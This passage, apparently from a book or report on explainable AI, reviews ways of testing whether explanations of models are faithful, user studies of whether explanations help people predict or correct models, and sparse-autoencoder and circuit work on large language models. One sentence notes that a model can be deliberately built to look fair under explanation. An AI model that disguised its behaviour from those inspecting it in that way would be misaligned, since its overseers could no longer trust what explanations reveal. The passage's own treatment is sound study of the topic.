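Kauffmann and colleagues could check their explanations of the defect detector by changing the photographs, but most explanations never get a check like that. Nobody can compare them with a known correct explanation either, because people use them on models whose workings they don't know. Phillips and colleagues point out that researchers had standard measures of whether a system's decisions are correct but were still developing measures of whether its explanations are. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed 15 surveys of the field in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*. Faithfulness was among the four most widely accepted criteria, but they found no threshold for how faithful an explanation has to be.

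Fleisher's defence of surrogates and Rudin's attack on them both depend on how far explanations diverge from the models they explain. Researchers mainly try to measure this by rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation, deleting the inputs it identifies as important, retraining the model without those inputs, or scrambling the model to see whether the explanation changes.

### Rebuilding the predictions

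If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, a reader should be able to work out the model's outputs from it. This is easy to test for a surrogate, by running both models on new cases and counting how often they agree. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) extended the test to partial dependence plots, SHAP and LIME. Selbæk and Hammer read each input's effect off the explanation, add up the effects and compare the total with the model's output on cases that the explanation method wasn't given. They fit only the overall level, so a good score can't come from a program that fills in what the explanation left out.

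The loan model shows what this measures. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the same sum as LIME does when every variant counts equally:

10 + 20S + 30D + 20M

This sum of separate effects accounts for 81% of the variance in the scores, but it is wrong by exactly 10 points for every kind of applicant, because no such sum can reproduce the 40-point bonus.

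Selbæk and Hammer proved that when the inputs are independent, no other sum of single-input effects does better than partial dependence. But inputs in real data are usually dependent, and SHAP performed best on the study's 13 real datasets.

Agreement on outputs doesn't show that an explanation gives the right reasons, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) stress in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Suppose the applicants with no missed payments in the lender's records are exactly the ones who have a savings account. A surrogate that uses savings accounts instead of missed payments will agree with the lender's model on every record, even though the model doesn't use savings accounts.

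### Deleting the inputs that supposedly matter

A deletion test changes the input and watches the model. Two common versions, which DeYoung and colleagues formulated for text, are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

An explanation picks out a set of inputs R from the case x. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score s falls when R is removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only R is kept. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

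The loan applicant who answers yes to every question scores 90. Suppose an explanation of that score may name only one input, and deleting an input means changing its answer to no.

| Input named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 70 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Low debt | 40 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
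| No missed payments | 50 | 40 | 20 | 70 |

Steady income is the worst explanation by comprehensiveness, which measures how far the score falls when a feature is removed, and the best by sufficiency, which measures how high the score is with that feature alone. This is because low debt and a clean record add many points together but few separately, so removing either one lowers the score a lot, though neither raises it much alone. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that these two measures and a third, called infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

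The result also depends on what replaces a deleted input. If the tester averages over yes and no for each deleted input instead of setting it to no, low debt alone gives a score of 60 and each of the other inputs alone gives 55. Low debt is then the best explanation by sufficiency too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of attribution methods in deletion tests depend heavily on this choice.

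Deleting pixels from an image can also produce a picture unlike anything the model has seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a uniform colour. A network that identified 76.68% of the original photographs correctly identified 0.5% of the damaged ones. But networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the useful information, so the first network must have failed largely because they were unfamiliar.

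Developers can prevent this problem when building a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of deletions and the model's training included inputs with such deletions. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a finished model.

### Retraining without them

Hooker and colleagues' solution was a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, replaced the top-ranked ones in both the training and test sets, and trained new networks on the altered images. The more accuracy falls, the better the method was at finding informative pixels.

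They tried 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Three basic methods did no better than deleting pixels at random:

- simple gradient maps, which show the effect of a slight change in each pixel
- *integrated gradients*, which adds up such effects on the way from a blank image to the real one
- *guided backpropagation*, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels

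Two methods that combine many maps of slightly altered copies of the image did far better.

One weakness of ROAR is that it tests new networks, not the one being explained. Another is that deleting an input may make no difference if a second input carries the same information. A more basic fault is that an attribution map can get a better ROAR result without containing more information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurring the map improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though the blurring program never sees the model.

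The likely reason is the shape of the deleted area. In one experiment with photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when the deleted half of each picture consisted of scattered random pixels and 28% when it was a single random rectangle. Neither procedure used information about the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, so shape may also explain part of those methods' advantage.

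### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. A neural network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the adjustable numbers on its connections. The researchers replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the saliency maps. A map that hardly changes once all the weights are random can't have been showing what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize the training images, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

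Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, did not change however many layers were scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several rounds of scrambling, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against. A map that outlines the bird can therefore convince a viewer even if it doesn't reflect what the network computes.

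The test can rule a method out, but passing it proves little, because a program that used the weights only to generate random noise would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. This time guided backpropagation passed, as did the simple gradient. The paper accepts the principle behind the test but concludes that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, still lists it as a test of faithfulness.

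### Different explanations of the same prediction

Different explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often run into this. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

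Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed much better on images when both scored large patches instead of single pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). When practitioners were asked how they resolve such conflicts, 86% of their answers showed that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

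Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the loan applicant with 90 points, the LIME surrogate gives a clean payment record more weight than a steady income, while Shapley values, with the all-no applicant as the baseline, give them equal weight. LIME estimates how the score changes among similar applicants, and Shapley values divide the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score among the features.

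For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful is incomplete until someone states what the explanation claims. The evaluator then has to choose which cases to compare, what response from the model would support the claim, and how to combine the results. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the "principal reasons". One bank has proposed choosing the reasons by their average Shapley-style contribution. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose and format of the notice justify some parts of that procedure but not others. An applicant told that missed payments were a principal reason may well assume that she would have got the loan with a clean record, but a large contribution doesn't guarantee that.

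Retraining a model can change its explanations even when the explanation method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and finds that their SHAP attributions can differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input.

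The proof is short. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income carry nearly the same information. Some equally accurate models will rely more on income and others more on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for some models and the ratio first for others, so it can be stable only if it ranks the two as tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. But the average describes a group of models, so it may not explain the decision of the one model that refused an applicant.

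Some rankings are more stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bands, as a lender might group ages. With three bands of equal width, SHAP values typically shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking, but the top never changed.

These results all concern honest mistakes, but Phillips and colleagues also recognize that someone can deliberately build a model to look fair under explanation.

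### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can learn about a model from an attribution alone. A typical question is whether raising an input a little would raise or lower the output. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: as with Shapley values, the attributions account for the whole difference from the baseline. (Caraker and colleagues use the same word for something else.)
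- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of moderate size usually are.

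Let p be the chance that the user correctly recognizes a model in which the output rises, and q the chance of correctly recognizing one in which it falls, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0 = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than a guess.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero.

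| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 60 |
| $30,000 | 50 | 50 |
| $40,000 | 60 | 40 |

Lenders A and B both give an applicant who earns $30,000 a score of 50, 30 more than the baseline. By completeness, her income gets an attribution of 30 from both. But earning more would raise her score with lender A and lower it with lender B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution, because its behaviour further away can be adjusted to give the required sum. Linearity extends this construction to models with many inputs.

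The theorem is about the worst case, and it doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is simple. In a weighted sum, for example, the attribution and the baseline together reveal the direction. The theorem also doesn't cover every method. The simple gradient did badly in ROAR, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change in an input would matter, so a method's faithfulness depends on the question it is used to answer.

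Explanation methods might still work better on real models than in the worst case, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method to judge whether increasing or decreasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

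More recent work on language models also found that SHAP did poorly at identifying the direction of a feature's effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested it on 116 features, here meaning patterns that a separate program had extracted from a model's internal activity. The researchers changed each feature directly and compared the effects with the SHAP values. The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.28 for the size of the effects and close to zero for their direction.

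Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about a model and then querying it repeatedly. In one example, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether any of ten inputs noticeably affects the output, with no false alarms. This supports letting loan applicants put what-if questions to the lender's real model, although someone else has to allow and pay for the queries.

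### Planting the answer

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer if they make the test case themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues did this by testing LIME on models whose important features they could read directly, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features.

Knowing the true pattern in the data isn't enough to test whether an explanation matches the model. A researcher might generate loan records in which only debt affects repayment, but a model trained on them could still pick up an accidental pattern. If an explanation correctly reported that the model used this pattern, the test would mark it wrong. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs artificial data with neural networks whose weights the researchers set by hand.

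Miró-Nicolau and colleagues check explanations against the measured behaviour of a trained model. They build on an earlier set of artificial bird pictures made of separate parts, such as beaks and wings. A researcher can remove a wing without leaving a hole that would itself affect the model's output, so the change in output is used as the wing's correct importance. They extended the method to black-and-white images, tables and time series, tested nine widely used explanation methods and found significant limitations.

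Even this answer key depends on which question is asked. For the loan applicant with 90 points, removing one input at a time gives debt and payment record 20 points more each than their Shapley values do. Scoring against this key would penalize Shapley values for splitting the bonus, as they are designed to do.

Researchers can also test measures of explanation quality by planting known faults in explanations. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by a known amount and checked whether six measures detected the damage. One of the measures, infidelity, failed to detect that an explanation's values had been shuffled. Two measures that reward simplicity gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones. A company that reports a good score on one such measure may therefore have shown very little about the quality of its explanations.

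### Surrogates consulted in advance and models that need none

Consulting a surrogate before a decision doesn't make the surrogate more faithful. A website might offer borrowers the surrogate that uses savings accounts. Its predictions match the lender's decisions on every past record, so it would pass any agreement test based on those records. The surrogate predicts that a borrower with low debt and a missed payment would be approved if she opened a savings account. She opens one and applies, but the lender refuses her.

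The test missed the problem because it used real applicants, whose savings and payment records were correlated, while the borrower changed one without the other. Prospective tools encourage this kind of change, so developers need to test them on the changes users are likely to try.

A published points table that the lender actually uses matches the model exactly, because the table is the model. An additive model also avoids the problem in the income example, because its curve would show lender B's score falling above $20,000. Correlated inputs can still make these explanations unstable. Caraker and colleagues show that the Lasso, a kind of weighted sum that drops inputs it doesn't need, can give one of two correlated inputs all the weight and the other none. Retraining may swap their weights, and the lender would then have to publish a new table, even though each table would be faithful to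 its own model.

Readers of the table also depend on its labels. A label can be wrong because of concept leakage, where a value carries information that its name doesn't mention. A more ordinary cause is a credit agency counting a disputed phone bill as a missed payment. An applicant who believed she had never missed a payment would then predict the wrong decision, even though the lender's arithmetic followed the published table exactly.

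## Whether explanations help people predict a system's behaviour

An explanation can match a model exactly and still leave readers unable to predict what the model will do. The direct way to test this is to ask readers to predict some of the model's outputs and count how many they get right. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats this as a special case of testing faithfulness, in which a person or a language model makes the predictions.

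Being able to predict a model's outputs is different from feeling that one understands it or noticing when it is wrong. A loan officer who knows the lender's points table by heart can predict that the model will refuse an applicant with a missed payment on file. But if the missed payment is really a disputed phone bill, her prediction relies on the same mistaken record as the model's decision, so knowing the table won't alert her to the mistake.

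### Two tests of prediction

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tests in 2017, and Hase and Bansal (2020) turned them into controlled experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. If f is the model, x is a case and E(x) is an explanation of the output f(x), the tests work like this:

- In *forward simulation*, a person sees x and predicts f(x).
- In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees x, f(x), E(x) and an altered case x′, and predicts f(x′).

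In a forward test of the loan model, participants might predict whether the lender would approve someone with low debt, no missed payments and no steady income. The right answer is yes, because this applicant scores 70. In a counterfactual test, participants might read an explanation of why the applicant who scores 90 was approved, then predict what the lender would decide if she missed a payment. The right answer is that the lender would refuse her.

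*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a version of the counterfactual test in which the person chooses how to change the input and succeeds if the output changes, i.e. f(x′) ≠ f(x). This is closer to what a refused applicant has to do. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, one experiment in which people manipulated the inputs revealed differences that did not show up in forward simulation.

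Both tests are easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal used four controls:

- They tested people on different cases from the ones they explained. A LIME explanation includes the surrogate's estimate of the output, so someone who sees an estimate of 85.6 and a cut-off of 60 can predict an approval without learning anything about the model.
- They first measured how well people predicted without explanations, because people can learn a lot just from seeing examples of a model's outputs.
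- They used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. Their models were right a little over 80% of the time. On an ordinary sample, a person who knew the true answers could therefore predict the outputs about that often while knowing nothing about the model.
- They required a prediction for every case. Otherwise, an explanation that covers only a few cases could look good because people skip the rest.

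The third control matters whenever people know the subject. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations of a model that identifies birds by comparing each participant's choice with the model's. A participant who named the bird correctly was still marked wrong if the model had misidentified it.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanations. When that happens, a high score doesn't show that the explanations would help a person.

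### Five explanation methods compared

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two kinds of model. One kind classified excerpts from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 cases along with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They went back to the first 16 cases, now with explanations, and then predicted the same new cases again. The experiment compared LIME with four other methods:

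- *Anchor* gives a rule that makes the output very likely to stay the same wherever the rule applies.
- The *decision boundary* method shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output.
- The *prototype* method uses a prototype network, like the ones Rudin favours for images, and shows the known example closest to the case.
- The *composite* method combines the other four kinds of explanation.

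The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell after the students saw explanations. The first two columns and the last two divide the same 2,166 responses in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
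| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME's on incomes and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant. At the usual threshold, about one in 20 comparisons would look significant by chance even if none of the explanations helped, so this is weak evidence for either method. But the experiment was too small to rule out useful effects. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's 11.3-point gain runs from about 2 to 20 points.

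The students also saw the same cases twice, so some of the gains may have come from practice. A separate group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much.

In one case where the explanations failed, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as favourable. The rating became unfavourable after the researchers' program changed three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Anchor had given "bittersweet" as the condition for a favourable rating, so the students had no basis for predicting the rating of a sentence without that word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this case were right.

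The forward test also relied on memory, because the students couldn't look back at the explained cases while predicting. Some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. An applicant with a published points table can look at it while she adds up her score, so she might do well even if she would fail a test from memory.

### Easier to predict, harder to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a readable model on far more people. In four online experiments, a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated New York City apartment prices, most with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

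Participants who were given a model saw essentially the same predictions for the same apartments, and only the presentation differed. The model used either two inputs or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those given a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were much better at guessing its predictions than the other groups. But people who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worse at guessing than people who saw no weights.

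Seeing the two weights didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although on average they would have done better by copying it. The model greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, pricing it $700,000 above an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. More surprisingly, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average produced the same result.

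In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the mistake as well as the others did. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments, people had been so occupied with the weights that they overlooked the strange layout.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this idea in a fourth experiment with 800 people, some of whom saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model, as it had before, but with the warning it made no significant difference. They suggest that software could flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, or hide the weights until a user asks for them.

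### Asking questions instead of reading a report

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested whether people learn more when they choose which explanations to see. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the results of the 107 who finished and passed checks on attention and speed. The model again predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

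One group read a report containing every explanation, while the other picked questions from a list, such as what would happen if a particular attribute changed. Both groups could get the same information. They had been about equally good at predicting the model's outputs beforehand, but the group that asked questions did significantly better in a final test without explanations (p = 0.004). Its members didn't feel they understood the model better, and they were no more confident in their answers.

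Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 people in the interactive group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more what-if questions, typically after finding out which attributes mattered most. This supports Shneiderman's preference for letting people explore, though more engaged people may simply have asked more questions and learned more. Both sets of people nevertheless rated the what-if answers as the least useful kind.

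The experiment is also only a partial test of his sliders, because participants could ask only about changes to one attribute at a time. In 2019, H. F. Cheng and colleagues tested a freer interface that let people change a case and see the model's new prediction. Participants' understanding appeared to improve, but Mindlin and colleagues point out that nobody had measured how well participants could guess the outputs beforehand.

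*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) cautions that exploring a model gives people more information but doesn't guarantee that they understand it. They may not notice what they have failed to learn, and may think they understand the system in more detail than they do. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

*Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) reports two studies, with 40 and 107 participants, of people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand a system. Participants read explanations based on Shapley values and rated their own understanding several times. Between ratings, they did tasks such as describing how the system worked or predicting its outputs. On average, their ratings fell as they did these tasks. People who relied on quick impressions understood less than people who reasoned carefully,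 but felt that they understood more.

The students in Hase and Bansal's study also rated the explanations from 1 to 7, and the ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly. On the income data, the composite explanations had an average rating of 5.1, second only to LIME, but improved accuracy by just 0.3 points. A company that asks users whether its explanations are clear could easily get good ratings for explanations that don't help anyone predict its model.

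### Decisions made with an AI's advice

A doctor or loan officer often already has the model's output and has to decide whether to accept it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of such decisions from 27 articles. It left out studies in which people predicted what a model would do, so its results don't measure how well explanations support prediction.

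People who had both an AI's predictions and explanations of them did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people with the predictions alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people with only the predictions. When Haag excluded studies with a high risk of bias, the 0.09 difference fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

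The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated benefit was 0.11 standard deviations for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Most of the studies used post-hoc methods, so these figures provide little evidence about models that people can read directly.

A small average benefit can hide larger effects in opposite directions, because an explanation that makes people more likely to accept good advice may also make them more likely to accept bad advice. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without judging its content. They also describe a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent reasoning from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. They would rather make users answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation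 be wrong?" before accepting a recommendation.

### Mechanism and gist

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) offers a psychological account of why more detail may not help. Broniatowski uses "explanation" only for the mechanism that produced an output, and "interpretation" for what the output means for someone's decision. This definition of "explanation" is narrower than the one Phillips and colleagues use.

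The account draws on *fuzzy-trace theory*, according to which people simultaneously store the exact details of information and its *gist*, a simple version of what it means. People prefer to make decisions from the gist. They form it separately from the details, so a more precise description of a mechanism doesn't automatically make its meaning clearer.

Broniatowski gives the example of a warning light in a car. The mechanism is that the car's computer has detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the gist is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. For a loan applicant with a steady income, low debt and a missed payment, the mechanism is the formula that produces her score of 50, and the gist is that she would get the loan if she had a clean record.

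Experts rely on gist even more than novices do, because they have learned which details matter. If a company tests several models for finding malicious accounts and every account one of them flags really is malicious, a novice might choose that model, while an experienced developer might suspect an error because the result is too good to be true. Similarly, someone who thinks "one bedroom and three bathrooms is odd" is more likely to question the apartment's price than someone who is working through the multiplication. Broniatowski cites the apartment experiments as evidence that too much information can hinder people.

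Predicting a system's behaviour often takes more detail than a gist provides. An applicant who knows only that missed payments count against her can't tell that a clean record adds no points when her debt is high. Hoffman and Klein, cited by Broniatowski, argue that people explain things partly by forming causal accounts that let them predict what will happen, and that researchers have neglected such explanations.

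How much detail helps also depends on the reader. People who are good with numbers can make better use of percentages and formulas, and some people enjoy mental effort more than others. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of explainability suits everyone, but that it may be possible to define one based on the skills expected of a particular audience.

### Volunteers and professionals

A professional who uses the same model every day may learn much more from an explanation than a volunteer who spends a few minutes pricing apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that experts might behave differently from their participants. For example, the researchers knew which apartments would expose the model's fault because they had read its weights and seen how much it added for each bathroom, but seeing those weights distracted participants from the mistake.

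Studies of clinicians offer some evidence that explanations improve decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 34 studies that measured effects on decisions, and 23 of them reported better diagnoses. In one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based on similar examples. In another, emergency physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Many of the studies compared clinicians' performance before and after they received help, so some of the improvement may have come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations.

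*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a more direct test in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall than those who did not at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones.

Professional training does not reliably protect people from bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians performed substantially worse when the AI was wrong, and that they often couldn't tell whether its recommendations were correct. Explanations often increased their trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made them more willing to accept a mistake. More experienced clinicians tended to trust the AI less than their junior colleagues did, though the juniors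 had more to gain from its help.

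## Whether large language models can be made explicable by design

A large language model takes in any text and returns more text, unlike a lender's model, which takes in a fixed list of facts and returns one decision. The language model produces its text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

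A points table assigns points to named inputs, but a language model's inputs are tokens, whose meaning depends on the tokens around them. In a letter to a lender, "missed" should count against the applicant in "I missed a payment" but not in "I have never missed a payment". The table would also need a column for every possible next token. There are also too many weights for anyone to read directly. Steerling-8B, a language model that its developer designed to be interpretable, is small by current standards, but its eight billion weights would fill eight million pages at 1,000 to a page.

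Researchers have tried to find readable parts in finished models and to train models that have such parts from the start. Unlike a points table, a language model can also write an explanation of its own.

### Looking for readable parts in a finished model

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that works out how a trained neural network computes its output by examining its parts. The basic parts are *neurons*, each of which combines numbers from earlier in the network into a single number, its *activation*. Researchers look for *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to something recognizable, such as French text or a mention of money. They also look for *circuits*, groups of connected parts that carry out a task together.

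Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are a poor unit for human understanding of a model, because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to a mixture of apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was *superposition*. On this theory, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Two neurons could represent three concepts like this:

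| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 0 |
| Income | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Age | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only one concept is present at a time, the two activations together identify it. But someone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that it reacts to all three concepts.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one point inside it. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild x from the list:

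f = max(0, Ax + a)

x̂ = Bf + b

A and B are grids of weights, and a and b are lists of constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second keeps most features at zero for any given passage of text, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example above, the autoencoder could learn one feature for each of the three concepts.

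Researchers, or other language models, then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature. They can test the name by increasing the feature's activation. When Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a Golden Gate Bridge feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate for part of the model and, like other surrogates, reproduces the original imperfectly. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features and reported that the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the later layers of a language model receive the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its predictions usually become as bad as those of a model trained with less than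 a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate is for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit takes several.

The common summary scores for autoencoders can be misleading. Autoencoders find readable features even in networks whose weights are random, so a good score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned. Some saliency maps failed a similar test, hardly changing when researchers randomized the network's weights.

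Circuits are harder to find than features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features influenced one another inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that this line of work doesn't fully explain *attention*, the mechanism by which a model brings in information from earlier tokens. They also point out that the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers have to trace a new circuit for each prompt. The resulting explanations are local, so even a hundred of them aren't enough to determine what the model will do with another prompt.

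Two of the leading teams have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it could test against practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to break models down completely towards catching and investigating unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change isn't an admission that a complete account is impossible.

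### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the evidence was misread.

Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image model behind many of the early examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

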